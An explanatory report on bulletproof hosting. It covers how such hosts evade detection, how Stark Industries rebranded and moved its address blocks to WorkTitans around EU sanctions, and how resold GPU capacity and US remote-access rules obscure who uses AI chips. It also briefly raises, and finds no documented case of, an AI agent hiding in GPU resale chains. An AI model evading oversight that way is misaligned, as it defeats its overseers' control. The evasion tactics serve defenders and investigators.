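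In another check, the researchers counted 2,612 flagged blocks that were likely to be innocent, such as those of universities, the CDN company Akamai, and holders who had registered before 2000. The paper gives an error rate of 4% if all of these were mistakes, but 2,612 is 6.7% of the 39,000 flagged blocks. Neither percentage includes innocent blocks of other kinds.

Later WHOIS records are less reassuring, because they make the flagged blocks look more like the clean blocks than the known malicious ones. The registries no longer listed 78% of the known malicious blocks, but they had dropped only 5.5% of the flagged blocks and 3.3% of the clean ones. This may be partly because providers take blocks back after Spamhaus lists them, and most of the flagged blocks weren't on Spamhaus's lists.

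Six of the 15 networks with the most flagged address blocks were internet service providers, including AT&T and Virgin Media. Some of their customers may run abusive servers, but infected office computers could also produce suspicious DNS records. The flags are better for choosing which address blocks to investigate than for filtering traffic automatically.

### Detection came too late

The classifier flagged about 17,000 blocks in the first snapshot. It flagged the others after 130 days on average, while the blocks that data centres recycled among customers lasted only 121 days. Most of the features describe behaviour over time, such as how quickly domain names come and go, so a block needs a history in passive DNS before the classifier can flag it. The average leaves out blocks that customers gave up before they were flagged.

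The researchers argue that avoiding detection would still cost a bulletproof host money, because leaving addresses empty would give it fewer to sell and abandoning blocks early would force it to keep finding new ones. But a provider that helps by moving its blocks around spares the host most of that cost, and the researchers accept that their method does not work against such a provider.

They suggested judging an address block when the provider registers it, using WHOIS data and the holder's history instead of passive DNS. Others have done something similar for domains, using DNS records to detect some snowshoe spammers before they appeared on blocklists. For address blocks, this approach would make detection depend even more on providers registering them accurately.

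### What outsiders could see of MaxiDed

The classifier assumes that bulletproof hosts rent as resellers and that providers register their blocks separately. Noroozian and colleagues found that neither was true of most of MaxiDed's servers, and only 24% of the servers they sampled were in a separately registered block.

This limits what the classifier could have found. Even if it caught 98% of the visible blocks, it would have reached only about 23.5% of the servers in the sample. At the 33% it caught on the purchased addresses, it would have reached 8%. The share of servers it could reach was probably even lower at other providers, because the researchers had picked reputable ones that were more likely to register customers' blocks. A block's registered holder could also have been an honest reseller that had unknowingly sold a server to one of MaxiDed's merchants.

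Blocklists did little better. Noroozian and colleagues used passive DNS to find MaxiDed addresses that hosted domains from 2016 to 2018, then compared them with up to five of six abuse lists each year. In 2016, the list with the most matches was CleanMX, which contained 85 of 985 addresses (about 9%), but Alrwais and colleagues had found that it had many false positives. The best list contained 40 of 906 addresses (4%) in 2017 and 20 of 145 (14%) in the months before the seizure.

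The blocklists were somewhat better at finding domains. Spamhaus's domain list included 696 of the 3,573 domains registered to customers in 2017, about 19%, but no other list that year included more than 2%. The researchers call the results disappointing and think they confirm that blocklisting does little to disrupt abuse.

Part of the gap exists because the lists covered phishing, malware, spam and botnets, while many of MaxiDed's customers were sharing pirated films or running VPNs. The database recorded what each package allowed but not what each customer did, so it can't be used to count the phishing sites the lists missed.

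### Servers built from the same image

More recent methods look for similarities between servers, so they don't depend on who registered the addresses. Hosts usually set up servers by copying a prepared disk image, and details of the original may carry over to every copy. One such detail is the Windows computer name, which often appears in the certificate the server sends to anyone trying to connect by remote desktop.

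A shared computer name can link servers at different providers. Censys' *Tracking Bulletproof Hosting and Abused RDP Infrastructure* describes how, in 2023, independent researcher Luca Mella investigated a server connected to the LockBit ransomware group. The server's name, WIN-LIVFRVQFMKO, also appeared on 105 other machines associated with malicious activity. By following the name and other clues, he found about 8,000 servers that Censys links to affiliates of LockBit and another ransomware group, Conti.

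Censys found 2,531 servers named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2, 85% of which also responded to connections with identical network settings. One had an open folder containing what looked like a control program and a cryptocurrency miner. Another had scripts for managing password-guessing jobs. Censys concluded that criminals most likely controlled the system image the servers shared.

*Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* (2026), by the security company Sophos, gives a better explanation. Sophos had seen both names in ransomware attacks in late 2025 and wondered why so many servers shared them. In December 2025, 7,937 servers on the internet had the first name and 3,645 had the second. Sophos researchers, posing as ordinary customers, rented a Windows server from a hosting company that used VMmanager, a commercial program for running virtual machines. The server was named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2.

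They also installed a trial copy of VMmanager, and its default Windows images produced the same fixed names each time. The names therefore identify a popular product, and two servers that share one may have different owners. The identical network settings Censys found would also be expected from copies of a stock image.

Over 95% of the servers built from these images had one of four names, and Sophos found criminal use of all four. Some criminal use would happen with any widely used image, but these servers were also unusually concentrated, with five hosting companies accounting for half of those named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2. Sophos found advertisements for a bulletproof host called MasterRDP, which it considers very likely to be one of many that lease such machines from providers that tolerate abuse.

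Censys suggests that organisations use computer names of this kind to block risky servers in advance. Sophos expects some of the servers to have legitimate users, but neither company estimates how many, so it is unclear how much legitimate traffic a block would stop. An organisation whose staff never work from rented Windows servers could more safely set an alert for login attempts from computers with these names.

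The method is also becoming less useful for new servers. The VMmanager images now give each server a random name, according to NCC-CSIRT, the incident response team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator. Servers built from older images may keep their names until somebody rebuilds them.

Other shared details are harder to explain by a common product. Linux servers usually accept remote logins through a protocol called SSH, and each normally has its own key, which investigators can recognise by a short fingerprint. In *What is ShadowSyndicate?*, the security company Group-IB links many servers to one operation through reused fingerprints. At least 20 of these servers acted as control servers for various attack programs. Group-IB also found servers moving from one fingerprint to another, which makes it harder to separate one group of servers from the next. It could not determine whether the operator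 was a bulletproof host or a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the access.

Censys combines several such clues to find resellers in ordinary networks. It looks for /24 blocks in which at least ten servers share a computer name, and for names that appear on many addresses but in only a few ASes. This screens out large clouds, where copies of an image are spread widely. It then checks whether the servers have attacked honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) or are running open proxies. This gives investigators a shortlist, but Censys has no independent record of which networks on it serve bulletproof hosts.

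The method screens out large clouds, where an agile bulletproof host can blend in best, so it works mainly on smaller companies.

Censys also used 80 days of GreyNoise honeypot data to measure how long attacks from a server continued. In 39 networks with a reputation for bulletproof hosting, it took a median of 43 days for half of the malicious activity to stop, compared with 10 days for cloud servers and six for home connections. The difference is partly due to the choice of networks, which had earned their reputation by keeping abusive servers online. Bulletproof hosting resold from a cloud provider would count in the cloud group, so the 43-day figure doesn't apply to it.

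### Published lists of bulletproof networks

Several organisations publish lists of networks they consider bulletproof. Silent Push monitors more than 200 ASes and describes some of the signs it looks for. One is a free email address, such as Gmail, for abuse complaints, where a legitimate company would normally use its own domain. Another is an unstable internet connection. One AS on its list had 48 active addresses, a single upstream connection and periods when it disappeared altogether.

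Silent Push keeps some of its criteria secret so that hosts cannot adapt to them. A company on the list may therefore not know what it would have to change.

It also treats hosts that advertise "DMCA ignored" hosting as bulletproof until further checks confirm or refute this. The DMCA is an American copyright law, and AlexHost, a Moldovan company that advertises this way, may have no duty to follow it. Ignoring DMCA notices is weak evidence that a host also ignores phishing reports. Silent Push found more than 400 malicious domains pointing to AlexHost's addresses in eight days, but it does not say how AlexHost handled complaints about them.

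Silent Push regards Spamhaus's Don't Route Or Peer list as a gold standard for some threats and has never found an AS on it that didn't belong there. It also considers the list conservative, because Spamhaus gives most weight to malware and control servers, so networks that mainly host phishing or investment scams may score lower than expected. URLhaus, a related database of malware links, had no entries for the AS with 48 active addresses, while a Silent Push search of that AS returned about 2,700 results, many of them financial scams. Silent Push sells a competing service, but a database of malware links would miss scam sites that contain no malware.

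Lists of bulletproof ASes work best against hosts that run their own networks. Silent Push says that most bulletproof hosts do, but Spamhaus's Arnold reports that most get their components through reseller schemes. Both could be right, since a host can have its own AS number and still rent its addresses and servers. However, these lists will not include a host that only rents servers inside a large provider's AS.

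### What the joint guidance recommends

The guidance from CISA and its partners advises against blocking by AS alone. It recommends that internet service providers and other organisations use commercial and free sources to build a list of addresses, ranges and ASes they are highly confident are malicious. The free sources it names include Spamhaus's list and ipapi.is, which ranks the 1,000 ASes and 5,000 address ranges it considers most abusive.

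For each entry, an organisation should consider how much malicious and legitimate traffic a filter would stop. It can then filter a whole AS, a range or a single address, or not filter at all. It should log the AS and address of each connection and raise an alert when one matches the list. It can begin with alerts alone to find out what it would have blocked.

The agencies also recommend that organisations review the list regularly and automatically and remove addresses that have changed hands, because an address block may go to an honest customer after the reseller leaves. Organisations that filter an AS by listing its addresses need to refresh that list as well. They should record when and why they added each filter so that staff can answer people who ask why they are blocked.

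Legitimate CDNs can also look suspicious because they serve many domain names from changing addresses, as hosts that rotate their customers do. The guidance therefore suggests exempting the CDNs that an organisation expects to see. Funnull was itself a CDN, but an exemption for known companies such as Akamai would not have covered it.

The agencies do not estimate how much crime these measures would prevent. They hope that filtering will push criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints and takedown requests. That would help against hosts that run their own networks. Agile bulletproof hosts already rent from legitimate providers, so filtering would do little against them unless those providers acted quickly.

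### What blocking costs other customers

If 85% of the classifier's flags were right, about 2,800 of the blocks it flagged in a snapshot were false positives. At 130 addresses each, the average for European sub-allocations, a filter that blocked every flagged range would cut off about 365,000 addresses belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. With the higher false positive rate, the number would be over a million.

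The harm also depends on who applies the filter. A dental practice that blocks a foreign address range may never need to reach it. If an internet service provider blocks the same range, all its customers lose access, and the people renting the addresses lose every visitor who uses that provider. The guidance therefore recommends that service providers tell customers what they are filtering and consider letting them opt out. They can also offer stricter filters to customers who want them.

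A block can be hard to correct because whoever notices it may not know which company along the route applied it. Organisations should ask their upstream provider how it handles requests to lift a block, and whether it lifts the block for everyone or only for the customer who asked. If it lifts the block only for that customer, an honest business in the blocked range stays unreachable for the provider's other customers until each of them asks too.

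## Stark Industries Solutions and rebranding under sanctions

Lists of bulletproof networks identify a host by its company name, AS number and address blocks, and a host can change the first two in a few weeks. Stark Industries Solutions changed both around the time the European Union sanctioned it in May 2025. Because it had its own network and address blocks, it left public records that an agile reseller would not have left.

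### The company and its customers

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered Stark in the United Kingdom on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Its London office was a maildrop. The brothers' other company, PQ Hosting, provided the service. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), Ivan described Stark as a "white label" brand that let resellers sell PQ Hosting's servers without PQ Hosting dealing with the customers. Recorded Future thinks Stark existed mainly to hide who ran the hosting. Ivan had earlier run Morenehost, a host notorious for abuse.

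Soon after the invasion, the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) was using Stark for large denial-of-service attacks. Recorded Future also traced the criminal group FIN7 to Stark's servers, along with operations linked to the Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Chinese states. According to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), Stark reportedly hosted websites connected to Doppelgänger, a Russia-linked disinformation campaign. Stark also offered dozens of VPN and proxy services, which conceal where traffic comes from.

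This evidence shows who used Stark's servers but not what the brothers knew. *Dutch authorities dismantle hosting network allegedly used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (Paganini, 2026) reports allegations from the journalism group Correctiv and a 2024 intelligence report that the brothers have links to Russian intelligence. The brothers deny working for any security service and call the claims defamation.

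PQ Hosting stated in the address registry that it would forward the contents of any abuse email "directly on to our client for handling". Many honest hosts also forward complaints to their clients.

### What the EU listed

On 20 May 2025 the EU added Stark and both brothers to its sanctions list for people and companies that support Russia's destabilising activities. The European Union (2025) said it listed them because Stark provided Russian state-backed actors with services "intended to hide" their activities from European law enforcement and security agencies. The listing freezes their assets in the EU and bars people and companies there from making money or other resources available to them, directly or indirectly.

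The regulation mentions PQ Hosting in its reasons but does not list the company itself, although press reports often say that it does. Recorded Future calls this omission a possible "critical gap". It may have mattered less than that, because the ban on indirect support generally covers companies that a listed person owns or controls, and the brothers controlled PQ Hosting. The ban is harder to apply to a company with a different owner on paper, because someone first has to prove that the listed person controls it.

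The list also left out MIRhosting, a Dutch company that KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) describes as one of Stark's two main connections to the internet, along with PQ Hosting. An unlisted supplier can still break the law by serving someone on the list.

### Moves before and after the listing

The brothers had at least twelve days' warning. On 8 May 2025 the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, citing a leaked EU document, reported that they were about to be sanctioned. Five days later a new company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the records of RIPE NCC, Europe's IP address registry. By 16 May the new company held Stark's AS number.

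Other changes began before the leak. UFO Hosting, a new Russian company, joined the registry in March 2025, and most of the blocks it received from Stark moved on 13 April. By mid-May UFO Hosting was announcing 21 blocks of 256 addresses each. Stark had transferred 17 of them to UFO Hosting, and three were still registered to Stark.

Recorded Future concludes that the brothers probably expected sanctions, perhaps as early as April. The leak can't have prompted transfers made almost four weeks earlier. The brothers may have heard about the sanctions before the leak, guessed from press coverage of Stark since 2024, or separated their Russian business for some other reason. The creation of PQ Hosting Plus within days of the leak is better evidence that they were preparing for sanctions.

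Stark probably benefited from acting early, because RIPE NCC is based in Amsterdam and has to apply EU sanctions. It freezes a listed member's registrations so that the member can't transfer them. Any registrations Stark had already transferred to PQ Hosting Plus were in the name of an unlisted company and could be transferred again.

On 29 May, nine days after the listing, PQ Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and that THE.Hosting, under new owners, had taken over its assets. The same day, address blocks formerly held by Stark began moving to WorkTitans, a company in the Dutch town of Enschede. In late June WorkTitans became a member of the registry and received its own AS number.

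WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, but the vacancy search on its website didn't work. The Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, later called the company newly established, but the incorporation document that KrebsOnSecurity obtained dates it to 2019, so it was probably only new to hosting.

### What a rebrand changes

The table compares Stark before the sanctions with its main successors.

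| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Stark Industries Solutions (UK), PQ Hosting (Moldova) | WorkTitans (Netherlands), UFO Hosting (Russia), PQ Hosting Plus (Moldova) |
| Brand | PQ.Hosting | THE.Hosting, UFO.Hosting |
| Network number | AS44477 | AS209847, AS33993 |
| Registered holder of the address blocks | Stark | WorkTitans, UFO Hosting |
| The address blocks themselves | Stark's | Largely the same ones |
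| Dutch connectivity | MIRhosting | MIRhosting |
| VPN services seen on the main network | 35 | 33, of which 24 were the same |

The changes in the first four rows were paperwork. The machines, most of the addresses, many of the customers and an important supplier stayed, and these are expensive to replace. Customers didn't have to reinstall anything, and blocklist entries for the old addresses still worked after the addresses changed owners on paper. Entries for the old AS number worked only while traffic still came from that AS.

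Recorded Future linked Stark to the new companies mainly through the history in registry records. One IP address block moved from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus before the sanctions and to WorkTitans after them. The name on Stark's old AS number changed to PQ.Hosting and then to THE-HOSTING. Anyone can check these records, which makes them reliable, but a genuine sale to a new owner would leave the same history.

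Other clues are harder to reconcile with a genuine sale. Recorded Future found that several IP addresses now held by UFO Hosting still had host names belonging to Stark and PQ Hosting, one of which appeared to refer to a billing database for the migration. All three successors had registry accounts linked to the same Gmail address. Recorded Future traced it to Dmitrii Miasnikov, a Russian network operator who used it in 2020 to submit nominations for RIPE NCC's board.

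The shared address is weaker evidence on its own, because Miasnikov's other registry records point to a Russian company that sells help with registrations, and unrelated clients of such a company could share a contact. But the three companies also held IP addresses from the same source, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that PQ Hosting Plus reused a phone number from the original PQ Hosting.

In *Stark Industries Shell Game*, the security company GreyNoise compared traffic that reached its decoy servers from the old AS number and from WorkTitans' number. It found that malicious traffic from the old number peaked between mid-August and mid-September 2025, dropped sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost stopped by 10 November. Traffic from WorkTitans' number grew from 25 August. The kinds of activity were virtually identical, and the technical fingerprints of the connections overlapped.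 Those fingerprints reflect a computer's operating system and settings, so they would match whether the machines had moved or the same customers had set up new ones.

Stark's AS number had a new holder before the sanctions, but malicious traffic kept coming from it for almost 25 weeks afterwards. WorkTitans' AS number was in the public registry two months before much traffic came from it, so a defender who followed the transfers could have filtered it before the attacks moved there.

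Some customers seem to have left. Eleven of the 35 VPN services did not follow, although nine new ones joined. A KrebsOnSecurity reader who runs servers commented in September 2025 that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen a lot and most of it had moved to unrelated hosts, but this comes from one person's logs when the migration was only half finished. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". Spamhaus's figures for the first half of 2026 support this, since the network it listed as Stark Industries was still close behind DigitalOcean in new botnet control servers.

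### The arrests of May 2026

FIOD arrested two men on Monday 18 May 2026, two days short of a year after the listing. News reports give different dates because FIOD did not announce the case until Friday 22 May. SecurityWeek quotes the announcement as dating the arrests to 18 May, and FIOD's photographs of the searches have the same date. webhosting.today (2026) wrongly dates the raids to 22 May. The law firm Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) wrongly dates the announcement to 18 May.

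Investigators searched three business premises in Enschede and Almere and two data centres, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. They seized more than 800 servers, as well as laptops, phones and company records. FIOD suspects the men of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties, an offence under the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977.

FIOD named neither the men nor their companies, but de Volkskrant, a Dutch newspaper, and Correctiv identified the companies as WorkTitans and MIRhosting. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, FIOD describes one suspect, aged 57, as the director and indirect sole shareholder of a company it believes was a front, and the other, aged 39, as the director and sole shareholder of the company that connected the servers to the internet. NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia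 cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026) reports that FIOD questioned and released both men, who remain suspects. None of the reports mentions a court ruling.

De Volkskrant and the Danish broadcaster DR saw a confidential technical overview of pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies between 13 and 19 November 2025, the week of Denmark's municipal elections. It listed WorkTitans and MIRhosting as the networks the attackers had used most. According to Paganini, De Volkskrant also found that addresses NoName057(16) had used against European targets, including at least one Danish municipal website, had passed from Stark to WorkTitans. Outsiders can check the address transfers but not the confidential overview.

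### What MIRhosting says

MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the hardware and customers "had already been transferred to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared", and he told de Volkskrant that he ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions took effect. The company says it supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a network connection in another firm's data centre, and could not see WorkTitans' data. It has paused those services and started an internal investigation.

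WorkTitans first appeared in the registry on 28 May, eight days after the listing, and began receiving address blocks the next day. That doesn't disprove Nesterenko's account, because a sale of machines and contracts would not be recorded there. An earlier sale would not clear him either, since the leak came before the sanctions. The case is more likely to depend on whether the brothers still controlled or profited from the business afterwards, and whether he knew.

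MIRhosting also says that its traffic showed no spikes during the election week and that it had received no complaints before the press reports. Both may be true even if attackers used the network. A small municipal website can fail under traffic that a hosting company would hardly notice. The registry listed a contact at THE.Hosting for complaints about WorkTitans' blocks, so MIRhosting might never have received them.

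The ties between WorkTitans and MIRhosting are also in dispute. KrebsOnSecurity found that WorkTitans' owner had a MIRhosting email address and that Nesterenko had once introduced him as part of the legal team. Nesterenko says the owner was never an employee and did certain tasks under an ordinary arrangement between businesses. KrebsOnSecurity also reports that WorkTitans reached the internet only through MIRhosting. WorkTitans' registry entry lists ten networks that it planned to exchange routes with, including several large carriers, but a network can list a carrier without being connected to it.

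### After the seizure

Customers of THE.Hosting, UFO.Hosting and a third brand, GEO.Hosting, began reporting on 19 May that their servers, control panels and billing pages were down, according to Хакер's *Правоохранительные органы Нидерландов изъяли 800 серверов из-за нарушения санкций ЕС* (2026). The hosts later told customers that infrastructure in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria was permanently lost, and promised compensation and new servers in other locations. Some customers said they received neither.

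All three brands failed at once, which is further evidence that the Russian and Dutch companies shared systems. Хакер doesn't explain how a seizure in the Netherlands destroyed servers in four countries. Servers advertised as American or German may have been in Dutch data centres, or foreign suppliers may also have cut the company off.

On 2 June the data centre company nLighten switched off MIRhosting's racks without warning, according to CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026), which relies on the Russian newspaper Kommersant. An industry source told Kommersant that nLighten wanted to limit its own risk. The power was still off on 8 June. Dozens of hosting companies and VPN services that rented through MIRhosting went offline, including one with at least 15,000 websites. Some could not reach their backups, which were in the same racks. One VPN company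 moved to other servers, and its head said he planned to use only providers without ties to Russia.

nLighten's decision probably harmed far more people who had no part in the case than FIOD's seizure, which removed 800 servers from the companies under investigation. The decision came 15 days after the arrests, quicker than anything the authorities had done. A data centre that fears prosecution can't easily tell which of its customer's customers are sanctioned, so its safest choice is to switch off the whole chain.

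The attackers can also replace servers they lose. In July 2025 European investigators took more than 100 of NoName057(16)'s servers offline, according to The Insider's *Нидерланды изъяли 800 серверов у компаний, помогавших пророссийским хакерам*, and the group claimed the Danish attacks four months later.

### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

Three other hosts sanctioned in 2025 fared differently, depending largely on where their machines and owners were. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian supplier to the ransomware group LockBit, and within days Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The US sanctioned Aeza, based in St Petersburg, in July. In November the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it accuses of being a front to which Aeza moved its address blocks. Qurium, a foundation that investigates attacks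 on websites, reports in *Sanctioned, Still Connected* that Aeza's chain of suppliers survived, and Spamhaus was still finding control servers at Aeza in the first half of 2026.

Media Land, also in St Petersburg, came under US, British and Australian sanctions in November 2025. *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that American prosecutors unsealed charges in July 2026 against the company, its sister company ML.Cloud and three Russians, whom they had first charged in 2024. The prosecutors link the hosts to attacks on businesses in more than 20 US states and say the attacks brought in about $62 million. Russia is unlikely to extradite the three.

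The US Treasury identifies Aleksandr Volosovik as yalishanda. Yalishanda's rotating front servers were still running at ordinary hosting companies five months after the sanctions, though the accounts may have been in someone else's name. A Moscow court put Volosovik under house arrest, and Russia was not among the countries that had sanctioned him.

Police were able to seize machines from Zservers and WorkTitans because the machines were in the Netherlands. The delay was days for Zservers and almost a year for Stark, probably because WorkTitans was not on a sanctions list and investigators had to build a case that it was a front.

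### How sanctions reach a host

Sanctions make it illegal to supply a listed host but don't take its servers offline, so their effect depends on suppliers finding out whom they serve and fearing the consequences. EU sanctions rules generally excuse a supplier that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was helping a listed party. A provider that checks WorkTitans against the list finds no match, and it can use this defence until somebody publishes the company's connection to a listed party. Reports such as Recorded Future's from August 2025 therefore raise the legal risk for every upstream company that keeps supplying the host.

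This pressure works best on a host with few suppliers. Stark's Dutch successor kept its machines in a couple of data centres and used one company to connect them, so a single investigation could cover the whole chain. Sanctions on MaxiDed would have had to rely on hundreds of providers that mostly dealt with its merchants instead. nLighten cut off an entire customer, but no data centre would have had a reason to do that in MaxiDed's case.

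Recorded Future calls for coordinated sanctions from several jurisdictions and more action from RIPE NCC. In Stark's case, faster sanctions would have helped more than coordinated ones, because its successor was in the EU, where the existing sanctions already applied. A registry that checked transfers made shortly before a sanctions listing could have had more effect, because the address blocks were among the assets that Stark's owners kept. But the registry would also have to block transfers between companies with no convictions because it suspected that sanctions were coming.

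Bulletproof hosts already lose their AS numbers often. In October 2026 the FBI seized the website of Virtualine, another bulletproof host on Spamhaus's list. According to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026), Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their AS numbers in the previous 12 months. The count doesn't show how many came back under other names. Virtualine's network had taken over infrastructure from an older bulletproof host, Railnet, in February 2026.

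Virtualine also sold rebranding as a service. From March 2026, it offered customers a protection plan that would move a server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on after police made an official request about it. After the seizure, an open letter on Virtualine's second website said the company could rebrand and build a new site in a day or less. Silent Push found parts of its network still reachable, but only through very few routes. Virtualine can create a new name and website itself, but it needs another network operator to agree to carry its traffic before it can get new routes.

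## Resold GPU capacity as a possible hiding place

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, often reach their users through a chain of companies, as ordinary servers do. A startup may rent them from another startup, which rents them from a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. This can make it hard for outsiders to tell who is using the chips. There is no documented case of an AI agent hiding in such a chain. The US government has been more concerned with Chinese companies, which have rented advanced chips abroad that US export rules stop them from buying.

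### What each party can see

Neoclouds appeared because the largest cloud companies had secured most of the advanced GPUs, leaving many startups and research labs short of capacity. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* reports that there are more than 100 neoclouds and that they charge up to 85% less than the largest clouds. A newcomer can start quickly because it needs only a cluster of GPUs, not a full range of cloud services.

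Many neoclouds operate from buildings owned by other companies. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, leases essentially all of its 49 data centres, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Uptime Institute (2025) doubts that neoclouds could grow fast enough without space in other companies' facilities.

There may be more companies between the neocloud and the user. Brokers match people who need GPUs with people who have them, and sales partners resell a neocloud's capacity for a share of the price. In Haranas and Martin's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (2026), a manager at one such partner, World Wide Technology, describes a one-year deal for 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $5 an hour each. The customer would pay about $45 million, and a 5% share of that would be a couple of million dollars.

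The table shows what each party can usually see, though contracts differ.

| Party | Hardware | Payment | Tenant's identity | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | The racks and their power supply | Rent from the neocloud | Often knows only the neocloud | Little beyond power use |
| Neocloud | Owns and monitors the GPUs | From its direct customer | Knows its direct customer | How busy the GPUs are and how much data moves |
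| Broker or marketplace | A description of the machines | A commission or the whole price | Knows whoever signed up | Usually nothing |
| Tenant | Remote access | Pays the neocloud and collects from the sub-tenant | Knows the sub-tenant as well as it cares to | Its own, and perhaps the sub-tenant's usage |
| Sub-tenant | Remote access | Pays the tenant or broker | Is the end user, unless it resells again | All of it |

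The neocloud runs the machines, so it is best placed to notice an odd workload, but it may see only its tenant's account and not the user behind it. The tenant knows who is paying it but has little reason to ask questions if it needs the money. Some recent GPUs can also encrypt data while they process it, which keeps the machine's owner from reading it. As with complaints about ordinary servers, the company that could stop a user may not be the one that knows who the user is.

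### Ordinary subletting

GPU brokers have given reporters the impression that some AI startups committed to more servers than they needed. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, these startups are quietly trying to rent out the extra servers. This is not evidence of hidden users, since a startup may not want its investors to know that it overestimated its needs, and the new user may be another startup that nobody would object to.

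AI developers also rent from each other openly. According to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would spend tens of billions of dollars leasing computing capacity from its competitor xAI. Brokers told Contrary Research that demand was outpacing supply. Some startups could still have too many servers, since a company can sign a long contract and then change its plans. Neither publication gives a count of sublet GPUs.

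A peer-to-peer marketplace adds a different kind of intermediary. Many separate owners list spare GPU machines on its website, and the marketplace finds renters and handles the payments. The marketplace has the renter's account and payment details but not the machine, and the machine's owner may know the renter only as an account. It is unclear how carefully these sites check new accounts, and nobody seems to have published a test like the one Alrwais and colleagues ran in 2016, when they joined two reseller programmes as an invented company.

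### Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening its limits on advanced chip exports to China since October 2022. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips dropped in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly named among the ten largest importers of the most advanced American chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China as well, according to the article.

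An October 2023 rule banned exporting chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. It did not specify whether this covered chips that stayed outside China while a Chinese company used them over the internet, and many companies assumed it didn't.

The most prominent company in this trade is Megaspeed International of Singapore. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that it supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. The company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes even the sale of remote access as only suspected.

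If Megaspeed shipped chips to China, that would be smuggling, and the data centres would hold fewer chips than the export records show. Renting the chips out leaves them all where they were declared to be. Because renting appeared to be lawful, Megaspeed and its customers had no obvious reason to hide it from each other or from the data centres. The public evidence against the company is therefore not evidence of hidden tenants.

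The same caution applies to two details in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Nvidia's B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, but the article does not explain how they got there or whether anyone had disguised the user. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator can count its own customers by nationality, but it would count a Chinese sub-tenant of a Singaporean customer as Singaporean unless the customer disclosed the sub-tenant.

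### What US rules required before November 2026

For most of the cloud era, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export, reasoning that the provider ships no hardware, software or technology to the user. It gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. It also published two documents about rented chips. In one, a policy statement, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew that it would train AI models for customers in countries such as China and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.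 Few suppliers would know that much about a cloud company's customers.

The other document listed warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips. BIS told them to be wary of a cloud company that could not confirm that all its users were headquartered outside China, or a data centre that could not show it had enough power, cooling or space to run the chips. A shortage of power suggests that the chips will end up somewhere else. Missing information about users suggests that the data centre is genuine but its customers may not be who they seem. The guidance did not ban renting to Chinese companies.

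A January 2026 rule took a similar approach to chips that the United States allows into China. The company that receives the chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised people from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026), so a company in China is responsible for the checks.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, goes much further. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Online shops and social media companies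 may still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). Each chip's figure is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, and the total for a group of chips is the sum:

TPP of one chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 2,000 by the 8 bits gives 16,000, so the rule's threshold of 12 million equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Those chips would fill 94 servers with eight GPUs each. Uptime Institute puts the price of such an Nvidia server at more than $400,000, so buying 94 would cost over $37 million.

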